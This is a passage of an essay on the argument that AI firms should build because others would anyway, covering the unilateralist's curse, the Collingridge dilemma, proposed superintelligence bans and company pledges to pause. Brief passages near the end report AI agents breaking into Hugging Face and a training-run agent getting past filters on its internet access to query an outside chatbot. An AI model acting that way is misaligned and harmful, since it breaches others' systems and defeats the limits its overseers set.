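| Parfit in 1988 | It must, unless the chance that Birch would also stop is above 40 per cent | Depends on what it intended and had reason to believe | Left open |
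| Kutz | Left open | Everyone who knowingly takes part is accountable for all 60 deaths | Yes |

The consequentialist accounts are the most demanding because they imply that Alder would be wrong to refuse to build, as would founders who would rather do something else with their lives. Most people who use the argument for building probably want only the weaker conclusion that building is permissible. But if they reject the duty to build because a better outcome does not always create an obligation, they can no longer assume that a better outcome always makes an action permissible.

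Parfit's 1984 view has an odd result. If Alder would have built the machine anyway, the view requires it to refuse now, and 40 more people will die because of what Alder would have done in a situation that never arose. A firm's willingness to stop seems a better guide to how much blame it deserves than to whether it should build. Parfit's later view fits this better because it separates the two questions.

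The consequentialist sums count deaths without identifying who dies. Suppose that a million people are at risk and that misuse kills at random. If Alder builds instead of Birch, each person's risk falls from 100 in a million to 60 in a million, so beforehand everyone has reason to prefer Alder's machine. Afterwards, 60 people are dead, and each of them had only a one in ten thousand chance of dying from Birch's machine. "It would have happened anyway" is roughly true of the number of deaths, but almost none of these victims would have died anyway. In Jim's case and the case of the two killers, by contrast, the person who dies would have died in any event.

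Vaccines raise the same problem. A vaccine that prevents many deaths and causes a few is worth giving, and the doctors who give it deserve no blame, but the few people it kills would probably have lived without it. Since the 1980s, a US scheme has compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. Similarly, Alder could be right to build and still owe something to the families of the people its machine kills. It cannot refuse them by pointing to Birch, because Birch would almost certainly not have killed their relatives.

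Blame depends more on how Alder reached its forecast than on whether the forecast was right. Parfit asks what people had reason to believe, and Alder stands to gain a great deal of money from believing that Birch will go ahead regardless. If Alder made a serious effort to find out, by asking Birch directly or by supporting a rule that would bind them both, it acted on the best evidence available and may deserve no blame even if it was mistaken. But it deserves blame, even for a correct forecast, if it assumed Birch would be careless because that suited its plans.

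## Who is entitled to decide whether to build

If Alder builds the DNA machine instead of Birch, a million people face a smaller risk of dying from its misuse. Neither firm asked them whether they would accept any such risk in return for the medical benefits. Alder can answer that it could not have offered them a world without the machine, because Birch was three months from selling one. Someone can accept this as a reason to think Alder chose well and still think the choice was not Alder's to make, just as a stranger has no right to take your savings even if he invests them wisely.

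There is also a practical objection. When each firm decides for itself, the group tends to decide badly, even if every firm means well.

### The most optimistic firm decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations where any one member of a group can start something that affects everybody. Suppose a project is in fact harmful, and each of N members judges it separately with only the common good in mind. If each has a probability p of wrongly thinking the project is beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

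1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of five firms independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to build, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten firms it is 65 per cent. Because any firm can build alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

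One of their examples closely follows the argument for building. In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell no one, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by their account triggered the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

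The 41 per cent figure holds only if the firms make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes overlap. If they overlapped completely, the chance that at least one firm goes ahead would be 10 per cent, the same as for a single firm. But the model also leaves out self-interest. If the hope of profit raised each firm's chance of error to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead would rise to 67 per cent.

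The formula also bears on the claim that someone will build the technology anyway. If one of the five firms refuses, the chance that another goes ahead by mistake is 34 per cent. The firm that refuses needs some further reason, such as knowledge of its rivals' plans, to say that the project is inevitable.

A founder might reply that the model doesn't apply, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is worth the same whoever undertakes it, and the better-hands premise denies this. But founders can also be wrong about whose hands are better, and people who rate themselves highly are more likely to start companies. Others may have looked at the same evidence and decided that they would only add one more competitor, but they are unknown because they founded nothing.

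### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for cases where any one of several people could act alone. Under it, each person becomes less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias toward action that such cases create. They can begin by sharing data and reasoning. That may be slow, or dangerous if the information itself is hazardous, and well-informed people may still disagree.

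Members of a group can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, as experienced bidders do when they bid below their first guess. Each member asks what the project is probably worth, given that everyone else has considered it and said no. In one version of the model, a member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54 times the typical error, and a member of a group of four only if their estimate is greater than the typical error itself.

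Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do this reliably, so they also suggest that people keep their own opinions but let the group decide what happens, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Members might defer to existing laws or agree to follow a majority vote. If they can't hold a vote, they might act only when they think most of the others would approve. Bostrom and colleagues cite the biologists' moratorium before Asilomar as one precedent. In the example of five firms, the chance that a majority wrongly approves a harmful project is under 1 per cent, compared with a 41 per cent chance that at least one firm goes ahead when each decides alone.

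Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues first consider giving the vote to the people able to undertake the project, who are easy to identify. But some people never developed that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among frontier AI developers would leave out every company that had declined to become one. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a case in which two of the three agents able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions affected are opposed. They suggest that a vote of everyone affected might be morally better, but leave the matter open.

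The main objection to conformity is that it would have stopped people whom nearly everyone now admires. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and admit that, judging by history, their principle might not have done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that fear, loyalty and punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so another rule against it would mostly slow progress.

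Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also note that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. I would add that the stakes were different, since a mistaken leak would have harmed one country, which could have recovered. The LessWrong essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, need special caution, but says that people already understand the dangers there. People are still arguing about how large the dangers of AI are.

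Giving every member a veto would have the opposite fault. If each of five firms could block a good project, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it, they would block it 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. A worldwide ban that needs every country's signature has the same weakness, because one government can block it by refusing to sign.

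### Deciding before anyone knows the effects

Voters and legislators need some idea of what a technology will do, but early on nobody knows much about that. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) treats the dilemma as a trade-off between knowing a technology's effects and being able to influence its course.

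When leaded petrol was introduced in the 1920s, governments were not equipped to regulate pollution. By the time the damage was undeniable, cars and refineries had depended on lead for decades.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the dilemma to explain why his company did not ask for stronger laws sooner. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks of AI would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported rules requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Now that he thinks the risks are clear, Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

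Waiting for evidence was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it led to the problem that Collingridge described. In the meantime, the leading developers grew into companies worth around a trillion dollars, with shareholders and lobbyists, and the American military came to rely on Claude. A law that would have troubled a few start-ups in 2023 now has much more powerful opponents. Anthropic is one of the companies that gained from the delay.

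Collingridge saw alternatives to better forecasting. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised people to prefer technologies they could correct later, keep several options open, and make systems tolerant of error. Many small units are easier to change than a few large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its few developers and enormous data centres, fits this advice poorly.

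People can also foresee more than the dilemma suggests. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University points to machine-learning systems that help to make decisions about people. Researchers showed early on that these would discriminate if companies deployed them carelessly, and the essay credits those warnings with keeping the actual harm smaller. It argues for early steering when four conditions hold:

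- Progress is fast.
- A discovery can reach the whole of society quickly.
- The outcomes could be very good or very bad.
- There are ways to influence them in advance.

It limits the method to what it calls the technological horizon, the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's systems and institutions. Beyond that horizon, the only way to control a technology is to shut down the research. People who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to regulate it disagree partly about whether it lies beyond the horizon.

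### Responsible innovation and the SPICE balloon

In 2013 the social scientists Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a four-part framework for responsible innovation, meant to build early steering into research itself. Innovators should explore the possible effects of their work, including unintended ones (anticipation). They should examine their own assumptions and motives (reflexivity) and bring in the public and other outsiders early (inclusion). Finally, they should be able to change direction in response to what they learn (responsiveness), because the other three parts can improve a project but can't stop it on their own.

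The framework drew on a British project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Several universities and an aerospace company were studying whether particles sprayed high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. Cressey reported in *Canceled*, for Nature, that the project had a £1.6 million public grant and planned a field test that would pump about 150 litres of water out of a one-kilometre hose held up by a balloon.

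The water was harmless, but people worried about what the test might lead to. The funders set up a review called a stage gate, in which an independent panel would advise them whether to let the test proceed. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an Italian foundation that works on responsible innovation, the team had to manage the risks, comply with regulations, explain the project clearly, describe its possible applications and impacts, and find ways to learn what the public thought. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on the risks and regulations but wanted more work on the rest, and the funders postponed the test.

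The SPICE team cancelled its 1km balloon experiment in May 2012. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) collects the scientists' differing explanations. Matt Watson, who led the project, said that it was hard to imagine a more benign experiment but that it felt premature while no international rules existed. He was also uncomfortable that the delivery technology was covered by a patent application that most of the team had learned about only a year into the project. Peter Cox, who had directed the workshop that gave rise to SPICE, said that the team had never passed the stage-gate review and that this was reason enough to postpone. Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team and one of the patent applicants, said they were simply tired of waiting. The reviewers never formally rejected the balloon, but they withheld approval until the delay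 made the experiment much less useful.

Hunt regretted the outcome and gave a version of the argument for building. He said geoengineering would be so cheap that someone would do it "whether we like it or not", so it was better to do sensible research first. He also said he would be more fearful if oil companies held the patents. Watson was working on the same balloon and had the same facts, but he wanted rules agreed before the equipment went up.

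SPICE is good evidence that reviewers can ask whether a project should go ahead, as well as how to run it safely. It also shows how much depends on who controls the money. Hunt explained that the team could not spend its grant on a test the funder had not approved. A private company has no such funder. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without a review of this kind, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban on such experiments.

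Genus and Stirling also warn that responsible innovation can focus more on how to carry out an established plan than on which plan to choose. An AI company could consult widely about the safeguards on its next model without ever asking whether to train it.

### The campaign to ban superintelligence

The dispute over who should decide is now most open over superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

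The two conditions address different concerns. A company might help meet the consensus condition by doing good research, but being right about the risks would not be enough to meet the public support condition, because the public would have a say even when the experts are satisfied. The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, or what would count as strong support. It also faces the Collingridge dilemma, since scientists may be unable to agree that a system is safe until someone has built something close to it.

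On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to a summary from Sanders's Senate office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

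Congress would thus decide whether anyone may build superintelligence, and the agency would decide how companies may build everything short of it. This division depends on how superintelligence is defined. The summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read literally, that might include models already on sale. The press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a higher bar by describing systems that "surpass human intelligence". The biologists who refused to make mirror bacteria could define what they were refusing to build much more easily.

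The sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. The article also noted that Sanders and Bannon were aligned in opposing data centres. Sanders had already sponsored the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

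Sanders argues that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine the future, not a handful of technology companies. An act of Congress would give a say only to Americans. If America banned superintelligence and another country allowed it, the unilateralist's curse would apply to nations, with the most optimistic government deciding for the rest.

### Company heads, markets and governments

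Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, objects to company leaders deciding even how fast to go. Five days after Amodei's September essay appeared, Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei is sincere, but complains that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that commercial ambition comes first. "He is not worried enough to delay going public", Karpf wrote. Anthropic listed its shares two months later.

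Karpf's strongest point is that embedded evaluators are not like bank supervisors, who work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power, and many could earn far more by joining its staff. Karpf thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in fraud.

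Amodei has since asked for legislation, which answers part of this, but not Karpf's objection to letting the industry shape its own regulation. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI said Anthropic had so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models. He said he would be glad if the company proved him wrong by supporting a strong bill.

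The case for leaving the choice to firms and markets rests on how little anyone knows in advance. Followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek argue that officials lack the scattered information they would need to judge a new product, while customers reveal it by buying or refusing to buy. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that a market economy depends on people who pursue ideas that most others think worthless. Most of those ideas probably are worthless, but society gains from letting people try them because it can drop the failures and keep the rest. Armstrong argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because the many later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers.

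Armstrong's argument works only where mistakes can be caught later. He thinks people should worry about the unilateralist's curse when a disaster would be rare but extreme, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new, and in 2016 he said future AI met all three conditions. Market demand also reflects only the preferences of buyers. People who distrust a chatbot can decline to use it, but they are still exposed to the risk that someone else's model helps start an epidemic.

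Governments have a better claim to decide for bystanders because voters can remove them, but that doesn't make them more careful. In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished a company for insisting on limits. Regulators may also lack the necessary knowledge. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Common Dreams, argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one at a time could give dangerous work "a stamp of approval". They take this ignorance as a reason for stricter limits, while a follower of Hayek would take it as a reason for fewer.

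### What the public says

Surveys find little support for letting companies set the pace, but the results depend on the question. With its October 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current fast and unregulated development. The 64 per cent combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want to wait for proof, and the institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for a prohibition. "Proven safe" is also easy to agree with, because it leaves out what people might lose by waiting.

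Gallup asked about the trade-off more directly in spring 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. Eighty per cent of respondents preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. This is better evidence that Americans would accept a slowdown, though data security is popular by itself and the question did not offer a ban.

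In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent too far. All three surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and opinion may have hardened since. They provide a stronger public mandate for pacing and regulation than for a permanent ban, but they don't measure what people would choose if they were convinced that a hostile state would build superintelligence anyway.

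## What a firm that builds for this reason owes others

In Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard may break into a cabin, but he owes the owner for the furniture he burns and should leave when the storm ends. A firm that builds a dangerous technology because others would build it anyway has a similar excuse and similar obligations. It asks people to accept a risk because of what it believes about its rivals and itself, so they can fairly expect it to act on those beliefs.

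### What each claim commits a firm to

A firm that builds a technology because others would build it anyway is claiming that stopping alone would not solve the problem. It should therefore support rules that would stop or slow every developer, including itself. It can still oppose a badly drafted bill, but it should propose a better one and spend money and effort persuading legislators to pass it. If it fights a law that would bind it and all its rivals equally, it has some other reason for building.

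Part of the difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to enforce such a rule for AI. In July 2026, the signatories of an open letter wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow all frontier AI development, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). A company could pay for some of this work itself, such as research on how to verify how rivals use their chips.

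A firm that claims influence can usually list the techniques it has published, but it should also explain which rivals changed and why it thinks they would not have changed anyway. A prediction would be even more convincing. Anthropic, for example, has encouraged other companies to copy its recent voluntary steps, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build better ones. It could promise to report in a year how many have done so, and say now what it will conclude if none has.

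A firm that claims it will handle a technology better than its rivals would is judging itself, so it should let outsiders check the claim, as Anthropic has begun to do with embedded evaluators. It should also answer for the harm it causes. Alder, for example, should answer to the families of the people its DNA machine kills.

Amodei accepts part of this. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI law should not shield them from lawsuits. But Alder took reasonable care, so under this rule it would probably owe the families nothing. If a firm's defence is that it does less harm than its replacement would, it should pay for the harm it causes even when it was careful.

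Such a rule would also reward safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every maker of the machine has to pay $5 million per death. Alder can expect to pay $300 million for 60 deaths, and Birch $500 million for 100. The $200 million difference gives Birch a reason to add the same checks as Alder. The rule fails for a disaster that would bankrupt any company or leave nobody to collect. For those risks, outsiders need the power to act before the harm happens.

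Each of the firm's claims could also stop being true.

| What the firm claims | What would end the reason |
|---|---|
| Others will build it anyway | Rivals stop, or agree to stop if the firm does |
| Building gives the firm influence | Rivals no longer follow its example, or people outside achieve as much |
| The firm is safer than its replacement | Outside evaluators find it no more careful than its rivals |
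| Joining does not speed up the race too much | The firm takes the lead and its rivals hurry to catch up |

The firm should write down conditions like these before any of them arises. By the time one does, it will have staff, customers and investors who want it to carry on.

### Why Rotblat left the bomb project

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who at first told no one that uranium might make a bomb, is the best-known example of someone who stopped when his reason for building no longer held. According to Philosophy of Science Portal (2008), in 1939 he considered himself a pure scientist and thought it wrong to work on weapons of mass destruction, but he knew that other scientists might not agree. In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) writes that he eventually decided the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate (passage reprinted in Miller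 2005). He never meant the Allies to use it, "not even against the Germans".

Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb was an unusually precise form of the geopolitical version of the argument for building. He knew which rival he feared and what the bomb was for, so he could recognise when the reason no longer applied.

Joseph Rotblat joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir on a museum's website, describes a "disagreeable shock" that March. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Rotblat kept working, unhappily, because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Towards the end of the year he learned that they had given up on building a bomb long before. He resigned and went back to England, as he recounts in the biography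 *Joseph Rotblat*.

Rotblat had difficulty leaving the project. According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), security officers had a thick dossier that portrayed him as a spy, the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

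Many of his colleagues had also joined because of Germany. Rotblat reports why they stayed, based on conversations he had before he announced his departure and long afterwards. The most common reason was scientific curiosity among those who wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used.

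These scientists had agreed to build a bomb to deter a German one, and they finished it for use against Japan, which had none. Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, and perhaps a good one. But because the work never paused, they could adopt that reason without asking whether they would have joined for it. A written condition would have made that harder, especially if they had agreed on it together.

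Rotblat's own reason for working on the bomb had lapsed before he arrived, because Germany gave up serious work on one in 1942, but he found out more than two years later. A firm that builds because of a foreign rival therefore needs people who keep checking on that rival and publish what they find. For American AI companies that cite China as a reason to build, this would mean reporting regularly on whether Chinese developers are racing towards superintelligence, which is still unclear.

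Rotblat was also easy to replace, and nothing suggests that his departure delayed the bomb. He could decide only whether he himself worked on it. A frontier developer that stopped might have more effect, but it would have more people to persuade.

### Promises to stop

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that neared AGI first, and to assist it instead. This promise fits the argument for building unusually well. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It left the details to separate agreements but gave a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Brockman's remark that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", which is the idea behind the promise.

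The clause has a serious weakness, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and neither company seems likely to announce that the other deserves its help. When the leading companies are only months apart, each can also believe that it will build the technology first. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause.

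OpenAI has also changed since it made the promise. In 2017 Altman said it was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI removed the safety language from its mission statement, and its restructuring gave private investors and employees almost three quarters of the company, according to Fortune (2026). When Altman published new principles in April 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) noted that he wrote less about a future AGI and more about power.

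Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 contained a more usable kind of condition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, calls this an if-then commitment in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Anthropic would hold back the release of a dangerous model, and it would also pause the training of more powerful ones if its safety measures fell behind. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, except in extreme emergencies such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

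The written policy did delay one product. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that its forthcoming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei held the release back for almost a week of further tests, even though the company was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion and rivals were hurrying out models of their own. He called the decision "painful", according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. This was a small test of the policy, because the delay was short and the company could go ahead once the tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared.

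Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to delay dangerous models in February 2026. It would now delay one only while it had a significant lead over its rivals. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic's main reason was the protective version of the argument for building, and anyone who accepts that version as a reason to build should also accept it as a reason for this change.

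In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With the new condition, Anthropic has more or less adopted this as a rule. If American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a pause under the policy would last a few months at most, however dangerous the model. A pause would be shortest when the race was closest, which is also when other companies are likely to be cutting corners.

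Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends such revisions in general, arguing that AI risk management is too young for polished rules. He compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases, finds fault with and improves. He suggests that critics look less at how rigorous the commitments are and more at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions.

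This is a good reason to let a company improve its tests, because nobody knew in 2023 how to measure whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. It is a much weaker reason to let a company change what it promises to do when a model fails them. If the company can weaken that promise once keeping it becomes expensive, nobody can rely on it. Obsolete raised this objection in 2025 over a smaller change, Anthropic's failure to define its fourth safety level on time. A company could remain free to update its tests but agree that any weakening of the promise takes effect only after a year or with the consent of outsiders.

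Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches criticised it as a pledge that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will never slow down. That forecast may be accurate, but a firm that builds because others do should make this kind of pledge. By making it, the firm tells rivals that they could end the race by agreeing to stop. The pledge is worth something only if the firm also says how it would verify that rivals had stopped, and offers them the same access to its own work.

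### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. One at the Critical level, which could open up new ways to cause severe harm, also needs them during development.

According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

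The written framework probably helped, because OpenAI had already committed to safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But that commitment depended on OpenAI's own assessment of each model, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, before it said anything about Astra reaching the Critical level.

The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past filters meant to limit its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that by 28 September OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Brockman said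 the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

In this case OpenAI stopped alone. Anthropic's revised policy would let Anthropic continue in the same position unless it had a significant lead. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, although it gives no figure, and it remains one of the leading developers. This counts against the idea that no firm can stop by itself and remain competitive, at least when the pause lasts only a few weeks.

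However, OpenAI paused in response to incidents, and it kept control over when to restart. Someone who had read everything the company published before the summer might have predicted the August pause, but probably not the September one.

### Anthropic's delay and its proposed law

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, moving it from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the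 models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

Acting before an accident is better than what OpenAI did with its pauses. Reassigning staff also does more than delaying a run, since a company that keeps the same people on the same work may lose little from the delay. But Amodei has not said what result in January would satisfy him, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether the company met its own standard.

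The 14-day wait has a similar gap. It does not apply to research on safety, security and alignment (making AI do what people intend), and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as this research and what counts as research on capabilities. The two are hard to separate, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too.

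Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they train a frontier model or start using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
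- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The law would slow the frontier, either by limiting the computing power companies spend on new capabilities or by blocking models that cross set thresholds without better safeguards.

Amodei prefers thresholds to the other option under the last principle. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas.

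This is the clearest match between the company's argument and its conduct, because such a law would bind both Anthropic and its American rivals. Amodei promised to make the law one of his top priorities. Anthropic had earlier supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. In Washington, however, its lobbyists had promoted only the industry draft that Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticised. UA.News reports that one of them promised to revise the draft after it leaked in October. Bullock does not believe the draft was a mistake. In a post that Common Dreams reprints, he proposes testing the company by writing the strong bill that Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

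The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Eli Lifland, argues that the steps fall far short even if everyone is sincere. Lifland supports risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. But he estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all office work by only about three and a half to five months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. He and his colleagues distrust approving models one at a time and would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research.

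Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI made a related complaint to TechCrunch, quoted by Common Dreams, that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". An estimate by METR gives this some support. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Work that took twelve months at the old speed would now take six, or seven and a half with a six-week delay.

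These objections weigh more heavily against the proposed law than against the delay. Lifland's own figures suggest that one company can do little by slowing down alone, which is roughly what Anthropic says. But if a firm builds because a rival country would keep building, its first duty is to push for an agreement that includes that country. Amodei lists coordination with China as a step, and he welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments set up, but in his November essay he writes far less about coordination than about domestic law.

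Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely is too vague to serve as a stopping condition. He does not say what evidence would change his mind or who would weigh it, and the promise does not cover any of the ways the argument for building could stop applying. Even if every rival agreed to stop, he would still have his other reasons for building. Those may be good reasons, but people who accepted the risk only because they believed the race was unavoidable deserve to know that he might keep building after the race ended.

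### OpenAI's answer the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

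To compare models, OpenAI proposes a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI has begun to publish its own figures, although competitors can learn from them. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure.

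The measure has known faults. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They want developers to agree on standards, and they give governments no particular role, while Amodei wants a law.

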